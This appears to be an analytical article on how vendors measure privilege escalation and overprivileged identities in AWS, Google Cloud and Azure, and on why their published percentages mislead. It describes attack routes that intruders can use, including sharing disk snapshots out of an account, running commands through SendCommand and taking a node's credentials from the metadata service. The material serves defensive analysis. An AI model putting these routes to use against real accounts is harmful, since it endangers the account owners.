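- 2.8% of machines can escalate (28 of 1,000).
- On average, 4.8% of a company's machines can escalate (the mean of 2%, 12.5% and 0%).
- 8% of roles can escalate (2 of 25).
- 67% of companies have a machine that can escalate (2 of 3).

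An intruder who breaks into a machine at random has a 2.8% chance of landing on one that can escalate privileges. For an administrator, the number of roles is a better measure of how much there is to repair, because correcting two policies would fix all 28 machines.

Published reports switch units from one figure to the next. In three neighboring items, Unit 42 gives a share of organizations (44% allow password reuse), a share of accounts (53% allow weak passwords) and a share of identities (the 99%). IT Brief New Zealand left out the unit when it reported Tenable's figures, giving 52% as the "risk" for non-human identities and 37% as the "risk" for human ones.

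### The at-least-one rate

The share of organizations with at least one case depends on how common the cases are and on how big the organizations are. Let p be the chance that a given machine can escalate. The chance that it can't is 1 − p. If an organization has n machines and each is an independent draw, the chance that none of them can escalate is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. In every other outcome there is at least one case, so:

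at-least-one rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At Datadog's rate of 2.8%, an organization with 10 machines has about a 25% chance of having at least one that can escalate its privileges. With 25 machines the chance is 51%, and with 100 it is 94%.

However, machines share roles, so they are not independent draws. If all 100 machines have the same role, either all of them can escalate or none can, and the chance goes back to 2.8%. The exponent should be the number of separate roles, as long as each role is equally likely to allow escalation.

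| Machines | Each has its own role | Five machines to a role | All share one role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 25 | 51% | 13% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 94% | 43% | 2.8% |

Real organizations lie somewhere between the outer columns. There is good evidence that settings cluster within organizations, though it concerns the metadata service, not escalation. In Datadog's data, organizations enforced the newer version of that service on 47% of their machines on average, but 22% of organizations enforced it on none and 23% on all. If each machine had an independent 47% chance, an organization with 10 machines would enforce it on none in about one of 600 cases. Some of the organizations at the extremes may have only one or two machines, but that is unlikely to explain 45% of the sample. People seem to set up machines from a common template, and they probably choose roles similarly.

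The formula also shows that very different values of p can produce the same at-least-one rate. Suppose half of all organizations have at least one escalation-capable identity, and identities are independent. If each organization has 25 identities, p is about 2.7%. If each has 3,400, the average in Unit 42's sample, p is about 0.02%. The rate also rises as organizations grow. When an organization goes from 25 machines to 50, each with its own role, its chance of having at least one escalation-capable role rises from 51% to 76%, even if p stays the same.

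A whole cluster or identity can be counted because of one role or permission within it. Datadog counts a Kubernetes cluster on AWS as risky if at least one of its managed groups of machines has a risky role, so a cluster with many groups has more chances to be counted. Similarly, Unit 42 seems to include an identity in its 99% if it has any permission it hasn't used for 60 days. In Unit 42's data, AWS's ready-made policies granted an average of 2,320 permissions. If each identity had that many permissions, and each permission independently had a 0.2% chance of going unused, 99% of identities would still have at least one unused permission. The real share of unused permissions is surely far higher, but we can't infer that from the 99% figure.

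### Averages, large customers and severity labels

Averaging and pooling gave different results in Datadog's data on the metadata service. The 47% is an average over organizations, each counted equally. When Datadog pooled all the machines, only 32% had the newer version enforced, because organizations with many machines tended to enforce it on a smaller share of them. Datadog says it averaged to avoid overrepresenting organizations with many machines, which makes sense for tracking how many organizations adopt a practice. Verizon also weights some of its data so that each organization counts equally.

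The 2.8% for escalation appears to be a pooled figure, since Datadog describes averaging only for the metadata setting. Pooling gives large customers a lot of influence. In a pool of 100,000 machines, one customer with 2,000 machines on a single bad role would account for two percentage points. If that customer corrected the role, the published rate would fall from 2.8% to 0.8%, which would look like an industry-wide improvement.

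Averages of amounts have the same weakness. The applications that Yeboah-Duako and Datta studied had 683 permissions on average, but the median was nine. Fewer than a quarter of the applications (184) used an asterisk to grant many actions at once, and these held 98% of all the permissions. The paper's introduction gives a different average per application, about 419, which is close to the total number of permissions divided by the number of functions.

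Tenable's figure of 18% includes any organization whose roles for AI services have "critical or high" excessive permissions. Counting only the critical ones gives 13%. In the same article, Tenable also describes the 18% as organizations whose AI services have administrative permissions, which is a much stronger claim than "high". Tenable doesn't explain in either publication what makes a permission critical, so readers can't tell how many of these roles could take over an account, or whether the 52% for non-human identities includes roles that can only read data.

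### Missing data

The finding in Datadog's 2024 study about "cloud workloads" with too many privileges covers only AWS and Google Cloud. To find out what an Azure virtual machine may do, Datadog needed data about the machine and data from Entra ID, the Microsoft service that holds its identity. Too few customers had supplied both for the result to be representative, so Datadog left out Azure virtual machines, and Azure's Kubernetes clusters for the same reason. This was the right decision, because customers who connect both sources have probably put more effort into monitoring, and a figure for them alone might have looked better than one for Azure as a whole.

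Public code doesn't supply the missing data. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found 39 Azure applications and 29 Google Cloud applications but could use none of them, because developers on those two clouds assign permissions outside the project's code. Azure is therefore missing from both kinds of study for unrelated reasons, which isn't evidence that Azure is safer.

Missing data can also shrink the group behind a percentage. Datadog reported in 2024 that at least 6% of organizations ran virtual machines in their management account, the AWS account that can access all the organization's other accounts, but it could check this only for customers who had connected that account. Datadog's 2026 edition gives the shares of organizations that use various policies to keep outsiders away from their data, but only among organizations that have at least one such policy or a storage bucket.

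### Questions to ask about a published figure

Christey and Martin sort the biases in vulnerability statistics into four kinds: what gets into the sample, what gets published, what counts as one case, and how well anyone checked the cases. Applied to cloud permissions, these lead to the following questions:

- Who owned the accounts, why could the publisher see them, and which accounts did the owners hold back?
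- When did the publisher collect the data?
- What is the percentage a percentage of, and is one case enough for a whole cluster or organization to count?
- How many machines or identities does a typical organization in the sample have, and how many of them share a role?
- Did the publisher pool everything or average over organizations, and how much comes from the largest customers?
- Could another analyst apply the same test from the published description, including any labels such as "critical"?
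- Which clouds, customers or results did the publisher leave out?

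## Virtual machines and Kubernetes nodes since 2023

Datadog's study of cloud accounts, published every autumn since 2023, is the main source on the permissions of virtual machines. The October 2024 edition divides its AWS result by kind of access, separating the machines that could take over an account from those that could only read its data.

### What AWS machines can do

| Condition | Share of AWS machines | Published rule |
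|---|---|---|
| Administrator access | Under 1% | The AdministratorAccess policy, or a customer's own policy that allows everything without conditions |
| Escalation to administrator access | 2.8% | None, only the example of creating an administrator user |
| Lateral movement | 4.3% | Any of four permissions or combinations, or any of nine ready-made policies |
| Broad access to data | 17.6% | Any of 11 permissions or combinations, or any of more than 50 ready-made policies |
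| "Overprivileged" | Over 18% | At least one of the above |

The percentages for escalation, lateral movement and data access must be shares of all machines, even though Datadog introduces them with "Among these" right after giving the 18% that are overprivileged. An overprivileged machine must meet at least one of the conditions, so shares of that group would add up to at least 100%, but the percentages add up to about 25%. So 2.8% of all machines can escalate. If the 2.8% were a share of the overprivileged machines, only 0.5% of all machines could.

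The percentages add up to more than 18% because many machines meet several conditions. If "over 18%" means less than 19%, fewer than 1.4% of machines are overprivileged without broad data access, so at least half of the machines that can escalate must also have broad data access. Administrators already count toward the 4.3%, because AdministratorAccess is one of the nine ready-made policies for lateral movement. Without the data condition, the headline figure would therefore be between 4.3% and 7.1%.

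Broad data access is common partly because it is easy to grant by accident. One of the ready-made policies on Datadog's list is AmazonS3ReadOnlyAccess, which allows reading every storage bucket in the account. A developer whose program needs one bucket can attach that policy in a few seconds, but would have to write a policy limited to that bucket. The list also includes the policy that Elastic MapReduce, AWS's data-processing service, has traditionally given to the machines it starts. A company running large data-processing jobs could have hundreds of these machines without anyone having chosen their permissions.

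Some of the combinations give access to data in ways that aren't obvious. For example, a machine counts if it can list the account's disk snapshots (saved copies of disks) and change who may use them. An intruder on that machine can share a snapshot with their own AWS account, create a disk from it there and read the files. Datadog also counts machines that can do the same with database snapshots.

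The data rule can count too few roles or too many. It requires the permissions to apply to every resource, so a role that can read 200 named buckets out of 201 doesn't count. But a role that can read every bucket does count, even if the account's only bucket holds the pictures for a public website. The published rules also don't mention denials in other policies, which could block a listed permission.

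The permissions for lateral movement resemble those that real attackers use. One of them, SendCommand, lets its holder run commands on other machines through AWS's Systems Manager. In its November 2026 edition, Datadog describes a variant of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through software packages. The variant uses SendCommand to run its code on a victim's virtual machines. The same malware family also collects credentials from the metadata service.

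An intruder could gain full control from somewhere between 2.8% and 7.1% of AWS machines, either directly or by moving to a machine with a stronger role. Counting machines that can read an administrator's password in a secrets store could raise that share.

### The missing rule for escalation

The 2.8% figure matters most for privilege escalation and is the hardest to check, because Datadog's method section lists permissions for data access and lateral movement but apparently none for escalation. An outside analyst could repeat the data access test on other accounts and get a comparable number, but would have to guess how many of the dozens of known escalation methods Datadog included.

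The choice could make a large difference. If Datadog looked only for permissions that work on their own, such as attaching a policy to oneself, it would have missed machines that can pass a stronger role to a new machine. If it matched permissions against a long list without checking whether the account contains a stronger role, it would have counted some machines that can't escalate.

Datadog's other articles suggest that the company at least had combinations in mind. A Datadog article published alongside the 2023 edition already gave AWSMarketplaceFullAccess as an example of an innocent-looking route to full control. This policy lets its holder start a machine with a privileged role, but it isn't on the published lists for data access or lateral movement. If Datadog's escalation test covers the policy, a machine with only that policy would probably be counted in the 18%.

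### Google Cloud's default service account

Google Cloud's figures are higher than those for AWS, mostly because of how Google sets up new machines. Tafani-Dereeper (2024), in *Exploring Google Cloud Default Service Accounts*, explains the arrangement, which has four parts:

1. Each project (Google's nearest equivalent to an AWS account) has a ready-made identity for machines, the Compute Engine default service account.
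2. Under Google's older settings, this account automatically receives the "editor" role on the whole project.
3. A new machine gets the default service account unless its creator chooses another.
4. The machine also has an "access scope", which limits what programs can do with the credentials they get from the metadata service. The standard scope allows them to read storage but not to change it.

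A program on the machine can do only what both the role and the scope allow. With the standard scope, an intruder can read all of the project's storage buckets and download its container images, which are packaged applications that often contain passwords. If the machine's creator chose the unrestricted scope, the intruder can do everything the editor role allows.

Datadog found that 13% of Google Cloud machines had the default account with the unrestricted scope, and that another 20% could read all storage through the same account. Together these make up the headline figure of 33%. The 20% had this access because nobody had changed the standard settings. On the other 13%, somebody had chosen the unrestricted scope, perhaps because a program could not write a file under the standard one.

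Datadog describes the 13% as having administrator privileges on the project. This is slightly too strong, because an editor can create, change and delete most resources but can't normally grant roles on the project. The difference may not matter much in practice, because an editor can generally start a machine with any service account in the project, including a more powerful one, and take its credentials. The 13% is best read as machines that can do enormous damage and can often escalate to full control.

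The closest AWS figure is the 2.8% that can escalate, or a little under 4% if Datadog left administrators out of that number. The gap between the two clouds is probably real, because an ordinary AWS machine has no permissions until someone attaches a role.

The gap may be even wider than reported, because the test for Google virtual machines covers only the default service account. It doesn't count a machine that uses a customer-created service account with the editor role. Datadog's test of Kubernetes clusters included such accounts, and they were more common there than the default account.

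### Node roles in Kubernetes clusters

The machines in a Kubernetes cluster are called nodes, and they run applications in units called pods. In Amazon's and Google's managed Kubernetes services, the nodes are usually ordinary virtual machines, each with a role or service account. One node often runs dozens of applications. By default, a program in any pod can query the node's metadata service and take the node's credentials, so an intruder who breaks into even the least important application gets the node's cloud permissions.

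Tafani-Dereeper demonstrated this on a new Google cluster with default settings. He installed a web application with a deliberate flaw that let visitors run commands, and used the flaw to request the node's credentials. He could use them to read the project's storage buckets and download its private container images.

In 2024, Datadog found a risky node role in 10% of Amazon clusters and a privileged service account in 15% of Google clusters. The tests are too different for a direct comparison:

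| | Amazon clusters | Google clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Share counted | 10% | 15% |
| Administrator-like access | Counts | Counts (editor or owner role) |
| Escalation through narrower permissions | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Lateral movement | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Broad access to data only | Counts | Doesn't count |

The Google figure is higher even though the Google test is narrower. Tafani-Dereeper reports that another 27% of Google clusters had the default account with the standard scope, which lets the nodes read all of the project's storage. Including these clusters makes the test closer to the Amazon one and raises the Google figure to roughly 42%.

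The 15% consists of 6% that used the default account with an unrestricted scope and 9% that used an account the customer had created. Removing the default account would therefore fix less than half of these cases. Tafani-Dereeper reports 7% for the default account, possibly because his data cover September and October 2024, while the main study used only September.

The Amazon figure of 10% is lower than the 18% for all AWS machines, even though a cluster counts if just one of its managed node groups has a risky role. This is probably because people usually create node roles from a few standard AWS policies, none of which are on Datadog's lists. The test leaves out nodes that customers manage themselves, so the true share could be higher.

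Google Cloud's Workload Identity Federation keeps pods from using the node's permissions. A pod can still get credentials from the metadata service, but they carry only the permissions an administrator has given that application. Tafani-Dereeper found the feature missing from 28% of clusters, excluding a type of cluster in which it is always on. If it were missing equally often from the clusters with privileged accounts, about 4% of clusters would let an intruder in an ordinary pod use editor or owner rights on the project. The real figure is probably higher, since administrators who neglect one setting are likely to neglect the other.

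### Privileged accounts inside the cluster

Another security vendor, Orca Security, reports a much larger figure for Kubernetes. According to its *2025 State of Cloud Security Report* (2025), 93% of organizations have at least one privileged Kubernetes service account. A Kubernetes service account is an identity inside the cluster, distinct from a Google Cloud service account, and its permissions cover actions such as starting pods and reading the cluster's stored secrets. Orca describes the danger as an intruder reaching data and disrupting applications "across the cluster".

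An intruder can combine the two kinds of permission. After taking over a pod with a privileged Kubernetes service account, the intruder might use that account to start a new pod on any node, and then request the node's cloud credentials. If the node has a weak role, the intruder controls the cluster but gains little in the cloud account. But if it has one of the risky roles in Datadog's 10%, the intruder may be able to take over the account as well. Orca's figure covers the first part of this route but doesn't measure how often the second part is possible.

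The rate is also the share of organizations with at least one qualifying service account. If every organization had 500 Kubernetes service accounts and each account had an independent 0.5% chance of qualifying, the rate would be about 92%.

Orca also changes which organizations the percentage covers. Its summary gives the figure as 93% of organizations, but its Kubernetes chapter gives it as 93% of organizations that use Kubernetes, which are 70% of the total. If the chapter is right, about 65% of all organizations have such an account. In a later article, Orca omits the word "Kubernetes" and writes that 93% of organizations have an overprivileged service account. Readers would reasonably take this to mean Google Cloud service accounts, or machine identities in general.

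Orca also found that in 12% of organizations, at least one "permissive" role is attached to more than 50 machines. Orca's method section doesn't define "permissive", so these roles may not all allow escalation. But the result confirms that sharing powerful roles is common enough that one administrator's decision can add dozens of machines to a published count or remove them from it.

### The figures from 2023 to 2025

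In a press release that gave the first figures in its series, Datadog (2023) reported that 23% of AWS machines and 37% of Google Cloud machines had permissions that would give an intruder privileged access or wide access to data. For 2025, the Google Cloud figures were 23% of machines and 11% of clusters.

| Series | Published figures |
|---|---|
| AWS machines with sensitive permissions | 23% (2023), over 18% (2024) |
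| Google Cloud machines with sensitive permissions | 37% (2023), 33% (2024), 23% (2025) |
| Google clusters with a privileged service account | 15% (2024), 11% (2025) |

All the series fall, but they aren't independent evidence. Google's Kubernetes nodes are virtual machines, so a customer who gives a large cluster a service account with fewer permissions can lower both Google series.

The AWS comparison has only two data points and doesn't show whether escalation became rarer, because the 2023 release combines privileged access and data access in a single number. In 2024, 17.6% of machines had broad data access and only 2.8% could escalate, so the whole drop of about five percentage points could have come from data access. Datadog reported a decrease in "these insecure configurations" in 2024, but it gave no earlier figure for any of them separately.

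The wording of the test also differs. The 2024 total includes machines whose permissions allow only lateral movement, and the 2023 release doesn't mention lateral movement. If Datadog added that condition in 2024, the real improvement was slightly larger than the reported one, since at most 1.4% of machines could have entered the total that way.

For October 2025, Tafani-Dereeper lists "Organizations continue to run risky workloads" among the main findings and repeats the warning about AWSMarketplaceFullAccess, but his article gives no AWS rate or definitions. The drop in the Google Cloud rate from 33% to 23% is therefore convincing only if Datadog applied the same test in both years.

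The November 2026 edition has no rates for dangerous permissions on machines or clusters. The Google series stops in 2025, and the AWS comparison above covers only 2023 and 2024. Other vendors' figures can't easily be used to extend them. Intruder (2026), for example, examined 3,000 organizations over the 12 months to July 2026, but it ranks AWS problems by the share of accounts affected, so its figures can't continue a series about machines.

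Intruders now have more ways onto these machines. Datadog found that the median cloud workload had 16 serious software vulnerabilities in November 2026, up from four in February, and attributes the increase to AI models that are good at finding such flaws. A falling share of dangerous roles would therefore matter more now than in 2023, but the latest edition can't show whether the fall continued.

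### Why the rates fell

Changed defaults may explain the improvement, and there is good evidence that they can work. AWS made the newer version of its metadata service the default for a popular operating system image, and in March 2024 added a setting that makes it the default for all new machines in a region. The share of AWS machines that enforced the newer version rose from 7% in 2022 to 21% in 2023 and 32% in 2024. In the 2024 data, 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks enforced it, compared with only 10% of those more than a year old. The improvement came mainly from new machines, as owners left most of the old ones unchanged.

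Google made a similar change for organizations created after May 3, 2024, where the default service account no longer receives the editor role automatically. Older organizations get this change only if they turn it on, and it doesn't remove the role from existing accounts.

The new default is too limited to explain much of Google's fall. Suppose that machines in older organizations stayed at 33% and that no machine in a newer organization had the problem. For the overall rate to reach 23% by autumn 2025, about 30% of all Google Cloud machines in Datadog's sample would have to belong to organizations less than a year and a half old:

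1 − 23/33 ≈ 0.30

This is hard to believe of a sample of companies that already pay for monitoring. By the same calculation, the fall from 37% to 33% would require 11% of machines to belong to organizations less than five months old. The cluster figures lead to a similar conclusion. Only 6% of clusters had the problem through the default account in 2024, so that share would have to fall by two thirds to account for the drop from 15% to 11%.

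Older customers must therefore have made changes, unless the sample or the test changed. They seem to have started by 2024. Tafani-Dereeper found that 31% of Google Cloud projects gave the default account no privileged role, far too many to result only from a rule that was then five months old. Some customers had probably turned on Google's recommended policy and others removed the role by hand.

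Clean-up of this kind appears to be slow. Orca Security reports that alerts about badly configured permissions for non-human identities stay open for an average of 337 days. The AWS "instance profiles" that connect roles to machines were 416 days old on average. A customer who learned of a bad role from Datadog's 2023 edition might have fixed it only shortly before the 2024 edition. Customers can also improve without repairing existing roles, by giving new machines narrower roles and shutting down the old machines, as seems to have happened with the metadata service.

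Changes in Datadog's customer base could also explain part of the fall. Each year the company describes its sample as thousands of organizations, but it doesn't report how many were also in the previous year's sample. Since the machine figures appear to be pooled, one large customer joining or leaving could move them by a few points. This matters more for the AWS series, which fell about five points in one year, than for Google's, which fell 14 points in two.

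The most likely explanation for most of Google's decline is real improvement, driven more by long-standing customers' choices than by the new default. For AWS, real improvement is plausible but unproven. Datadog could test this by following the same customers from year to year, or by comparing new and old machines, as it did for the metadata service.

### Machines in the management account

Datadog found that at least 6% of organizations ran virtual machines in their AWS management account in 2024. This rose to 9% in 2025 and 14% in 2026.

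The management account controls AWS Organizations, a service for running many AWS accounts as a group. Companies use separate accounts to contain break-ins, so that an intruder who takes over a test account can't reach the customer database in another. But when the management account creates a new account, AWS by default adds an administrator role there that the management account can use. An intruder who gains full control of a machine's role in the management account could then become an administrator in every account created this way.

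AWS doesn't apply organization-wide bans to identities in the management account, where escalation does the most harm. A ban on creating users would stop an escalation in every other account but not in that one. AWS therefore advises customers to keep their applications out of the management account.

In 2024 Datadog suggested that companies end up running machines in their management account by accident. A company starts with one account, runs its products there, and later turns on AWS Organizations from the same account. The production account then becomes the management account, with its machines still running.

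More companies have adopted AWS Organizations since then. The share using it was 86% in Datadog (2025) and 96% in the 2026 edition, though the wording differs slightly. If the newcomers had been as likely as earlier users to run machines in the management account, the rate would have risen only from 9% to about 10%. If half of them turned the service on in an account that was already running machines, that would explain the whole rise to 14%. Datadog's explanation makes this plausible, but the company hasn't published separate figures for newcomers.

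Some of the increase from 6% to 14% may also come from better visibility, because in 2024 Datadog could check only the customers who had connected their management account. If more customers connected it later, Datadog would have found more cases even if nobody had moved a machine. The 2026 edition leaves out "at least", and its method section doesn't explain how Datadog counted the cases.

The share of organizations with a machine in the management account could rise while dangerous permissions on machines fell, because it includes organizations regardless of their machines' permissions. An organization counts toward the 14% even if its only machine in that account has no role and so no cloud credentials to steal. A role with dangerous permissions could do the most damage in the management account, but Datadog hasn't published how many machines there have such a role.

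## Human and machine identities across whole accounts

Virtual machines use only some of the roles in an account. Others serve employees, build systems, serverless functions and outside vendors, or are left over from projects that ended long ago. Scans that cover all these identities give much higher percentages than Datadog's 2.8% for AWS virtual machines that can escalate privileges. But these scans rarely test for escalation alone, and the best-known figure doesn't measure it at all.

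### Tenable's figures for 2025

The newest broad scan, by Tenable, found critical excessive permissions in 52% of non-human identities and 37% of human ones. According to the press release (Tenable, 2026), the data was collected from April through October 2025, with some AI findings extending to December. The release describes the sample as "diverse public cloud and enterprise environments" and doesn't give the number of organizations or identities.

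The report's opening pages explain "critical" more clearly than Tenable's article does, describing the identities concerned as having administrator privileges "or the ability to escalate to admin" (Tenable, 2026). Taken literally, this means every identity in the 52% either controls an account or could come to control it. The description doesn't show how many are in each group.

Tenable's earlier *Cloud Risk Report 2024* described its scoring more broadly (Tenable, 2024). Severity depended on the kind of action a permission allowed, such as accessing data, escalating privileges or changing infrastructure. It also depended on other factors, including how exposed the identity was, how sensitive the resources were and whether sign-in needed a second factor. Tenable published no weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much of a score comes from escalation. If its product still calculates severity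 this way, an identity with wide access to sensitive data might count as critical without being able to escalate privileges.

It is also unclear whether the 52% is a share of organizations or of identities. The marketing manager who gave it as a share of organizations was probably quoting the report, whose key findings seem to use the same wording. Tenable's article gives it as a share of identities, which is more believable. Somebody has to administer every cloud account, so it would be strange if only 37% of organizations had a person with critical excessive permissions. Tenable also reports that 53% of organizations let outside accounts take on such permissions. Outside accounts normally do this through a role, so if Tenable counts those roles as non-human, at least 53% of organizations should have a critical non-human identity.

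The 52% may be an average over organizations. For a related figure, Tenable writes that "on average" 49% of identities with critical excessive permissions had gone unused for 90 days. Among non-human identities alone, its article reports that 37% were inactive. If Tenable had pooled all identities and used the same test of inactivity for both figures, non-human identities could outnumber human ones by at most about three to one, but Microsoft put the ratio at ten to one in 2023.

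Averaging over companies would give a much higher figure than counting all roles together, because small organizations tend to have few roles and may give most of them broad access. Suppose nine small companies have ten roles each, six of them critical, and one large company has 10,000 roles, 300 of them critical. The average over companies is 54%, but only 3.5% of all roles are critical. These numbers are invented, but they show how Tenable's 52% and Datadog's 2.8% could both be accurate even if the two firms tested for the same thing.

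### An apparent tenfold rise since 2024

Tenable's 2024 report, based on data from January to June of that year, sorts AWS identities by the severity of their permissions:

| Severity | Human identities | Non-human identities |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 34.7% | 4.8% |
| High | 51.8% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 10.0% | 34.9% |
| Low | 3.4% | 17.7% |

The 2024 figures cover only AWS and probably don't measure excess, so they are weak evidence that the human share stayed stable and the non-human share rose from 5% to 52% by 2026. Each column in the table above adds up to about 100%, so every identity has a severity, even any that use all their permissions. Tenable calls these permissions "excessive" in the text, but in a separate chart of excessive permissions in AWS roles, 34% of human identities and 22% of non-human ones had critical or high excess, compared with 87% and 47% in the table.

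Tenable's result for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together is more comparable to the 2026 figures. In 2024, 23% of all identities across the three had critical or high excessive permissions, so the share with critical ones was at most 23%. If the method hadn't changed, that share would have had to rise to between 37% and 52% in little more than a year. Over the same period, the share of organizations with unused or unrotated access keys for high-risk identities fell from 84% to 65%. A change of method is more likely to explain the apparent rise than a collapse in how companies manage permissions.

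The 2024 sample may also have been small. Tenable reports that 38.18% of organizations using AWS or Google Cloud had at least one workload that was open to the internet, had a critical software vulnerability and was highly privileged. Only about 1% of workloads met all three conditions. Tenable also reports that 27.27% of organizations had at least five such workloads and 14.55% had at least ten. The three percentages for organizations match 21, 15 and 8 out of 55, which suggests a sample of 55 organizations or a multiple of 55. With 55, the 38% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

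### Where the 99% comes from

The claim that 99% of cloud identities have too many permissions comes from Unit 42's 2022 scan of more than 680,000 identities, which checked only for permissions that had gone unused for 60 days, regardless of what those permissions allowed. Unit 42 also found that most customers preferred the cloud providers' ready-made policies, which granted 2.5 times as many permissions as the policies customers wrote themselves. Few programs need everything in a policy written for all customers, so a result close to 100% isn't surprising.

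The figure reappears in Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), among findings from more than 750 investigations in 2025. It is almost certainly the 2022 result, because the number of identities and the percentage are the same, and Unit 42 gives no new date or list of organizations. The 2022 version defined excessive permissions as those unused for 60 days or more, but the 2026 version refers to excessive permissions, "some unused for 60 days or more", so a reader who sees only the newer version can't tell what the test was.

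ReliaQuest, another security company, didn't measure the 99% either. In its report on the third quarter of 2025, Alexander Capraro credits the figure to "researchers" in one passage, with an endnote, but gives it without credit in the list of key points and again later, next to ReliaQuest's own statistics. Infosecurity Magazine's *Identity Is Now the Top Source of Cloud Risk* then reported it as ReliaQuest's claim. Someone checking the 99% in 2026 would therefore find several sources that appear to agree, though they all probably go back to one scan.

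ReliaQuest's own figures are shares of alerts. In that quarter, 44% of the confirmed alerts from its customers' cloud security tools concerned identities, and 52% of those identity alerts concerned privilege escalation (this 52% is unrelated to Tenable's). Escalation therefore made up about 23% of confirmed alerts, but that share depends on the number of other alerts. If a customer had 100 alerts, 23 of them about escalation, and fixed 50 of the others, the escalation share would double to 46% even if nobody's permissions changed.

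The 52% is weaker evidence that attackers are actively using this route than Capraro takes it to be, because the tools in question mainly check settings. They can correctly flag a badly configured role even if no intruder has ever used it.

### Microsoft's counts of escalation and super administrators

Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021) contains one of the few results on escalation itself that cover all identities. The report drew on risk assessments at more than 150 organizations. For AWS, it found that more than 50% of enterprises had identities that could raise themselves to super administrator.

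This is the share of enterprises with at least one identity that could escalate privileges, so it is compatible with almost any share of identities being able to do so. The result is surprisingly low in one respect, since nearly half of the enterprises may have had no such identity. If 2.8% of identities could escalate, a company with 100 independently configured identities would have a 94% chance of having at least one that could.

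Two explanations seem plausible. An assessment may have covered only a few of a company's accounts, or Microsoft's test may have been narrow. Microsoft writes that the identities can "self-elevate", which suggests it looked for identities that can change their own permissions and left out routes through other roles or machines. It doesn't list the permissions it searched for.

Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, based on more than 500 assessments, found that more than 50% of identities were super administrators, which it defines as identities with access to all permissions and all resources. The share was more than 45% for Azure and more than 70% for Google Cloud. The report gives no escalation rate and no separate super-administrator figure for AWS, where the share may well have been lower. A year later, Datadog found that under 1% of AWS machines had administrator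 access.

The super administrator figures don't fit together as shares of one pool. Microsoft found ten workload identities (its term for machines, applications and scripts) for every human one. If over 50% of all identities were super administrators, a representative group of 11 would include at least six, of which at most one could be human. Workloads would then make up over 80% of super administrators. Microsoft gives their share as more than 40%, which is technically consistent with 80% but an unlikely way to report it. The company may have averaged over organizations for some figures and pooled identities for others. Whatever the reason, the "over 50%" shouldn't be read as the chance that a randomly chosen cloud identity is a super administrator.

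### Changes of unit between the two Microsoft reports

Several findings appear in both years, which makes it tempting to compare them:

| Finding | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS machines that can access every storage bucket | Two thirds of organizations | Over 70% of accounts |
| Azure identities with over-permissive contributor roles | Over 70% of subscriptions | Over 85% of companies |
| Google Cloud service accounts with excessive owner or editor roles | Over 80% of projects | Over 60% of projects |
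| Google Cloud service account keys that nobody rotates | Over 85% of organizations | Over 50% of organizations |

The small rise in the published AWS figures doesn't show whether the problem grew or shrank, because the unit changed from organizations to accounts. If every organization had three accounts and each account had an independent 70% chance of containing such a machine, 97% of organizations would have had one in 2023, a large rise from two thirds. But suppose one company had 70 accounts, all with such a machine, and nine other companies had 30 accounts between them, none with one. Then 70% of accounts would be affected but only 10% of organizations.

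In Azure, the unit changed in the other direction, from subscriptions to companies. A subscription is roughly equivalent to an AWS account, and a company can have many. If each company had two independent subscriptions, 85% of companies would be affected when only 61% of subscriptions were. The share of affected subscriptions could therefore have fallen even though the reported figure rose from 70% to 85%.

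The two Microsoft findings that used the same unit in both reports fell, and both concern Google Cloud. The drop in projects with owner or editor roles is consistent with the later decline in Datadog's figures for Google Cloud machines. However, Microsoft's sample more than tripled between its two reports, and the added companies may have been of different kinds. Tenable's figure for access keys also kept the same unit and fell, but a company can drop out of that count by deleting or rotating its old keys without reducing any identity's permissions.

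Some of Microsoft's measures did get worse. The share of workload identities that were inactive doubled, from over 40% to over 80%, and the number of workload identities per human identity also doubled. An inactive identity can still have powerful permissions, but Microsoft doesn't report how many of the inactive identities had them.

### Administrators that nobody appointed

Sonrai Security, which sells tools for managing cloud permissions, looks for administrators whose power comes from a combination of memberships and links. Shea (2024), in *Top 3 Identity Risks In Enterprise Clouds*, describes a user called Daniel who belongs directly to the all-employees and development groups. Through them he also inherits the permissions of the architecture, IT and security groups. No single membership makes him an administrator, but the combined permissions let him become a security administrator.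 An ordinary directory would show only the two groups he joined directly.

In one enterprise that Sonrai examined, almost half of the administrators had inherited their privileges in some such way, so a scan that counted only identities explicitly made administrators would have missed them. Sonrai chose this company as an illustration, so the proportion can't be used to correct figures from elsewhere.

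Shea also reports that machine identities made up 71% of the administrators in one enterprise, and argues that machines should almost never have such privileges. But if that enterprise had Microsoft's ratio of ten machine identities to one human, a human identity there would be about four times as likely as a machine identity to be an administrator. Human identities were also the riskier group in Tenable's 2024 figures for AWS, but machine identities were riskier in its 2026 figures. It's therefore unclear which group is more dangerous per identity. Machine identities probably account for most of the total risk because there are so many of them.

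### Unused permissions as a proxy for escalation

Microsoft reported in 2023 that identities use only 1% of the permissions granted to them. In 2021 it had reported that more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of theirs. Microsoft writes that the gap between granted and used permissions increased, but the two numbers measure different things, and both could be true even if average use was 1% in both years.

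Broad access lowers the share of its permissions that an identity uses. AWS alone has more than 14,000 operations, so an administrator would have to perform about 140 different ones to reach 1%. An auditor with read-only access to everything would also use a tiny share, but couldn't take over the account unless the readable data included a stored administrator password.

The number of identities with any unused permission is even less informative. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 identities have one and that 30 can escalate their privileges. Even if all 30 are among the 990, an identity with an unused permission has a 3.03% chance of being able to escalate, compared with 3% for identities overall.

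Removing unused permissions can also improve the statistic without making an account safer. For example, a deployment role might have 200 permissions but use only two, which let it launch machines and pass an administrator role to them. The other 198 only let it list things. Removing those 198 would raise the share of permissions the role uses from 1% to 100%, but the role could still take over the account.

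Microsoft tries to correct for this by singling out high-risk permissions, which make up about half of the more than 40,000 available across the three clouds. It defines them as permissions that could leak data, or disrupt or degrade a service. That includes permission to delete a database, which is serious but gives nobody new privileges. Microsoft's Permission Creep Index, a risk score for each identity, combines the number of unused high-risk permissions with the number of resources the identity can reach. The deployment role might get a low score because it uses both of its dangerous permissions.

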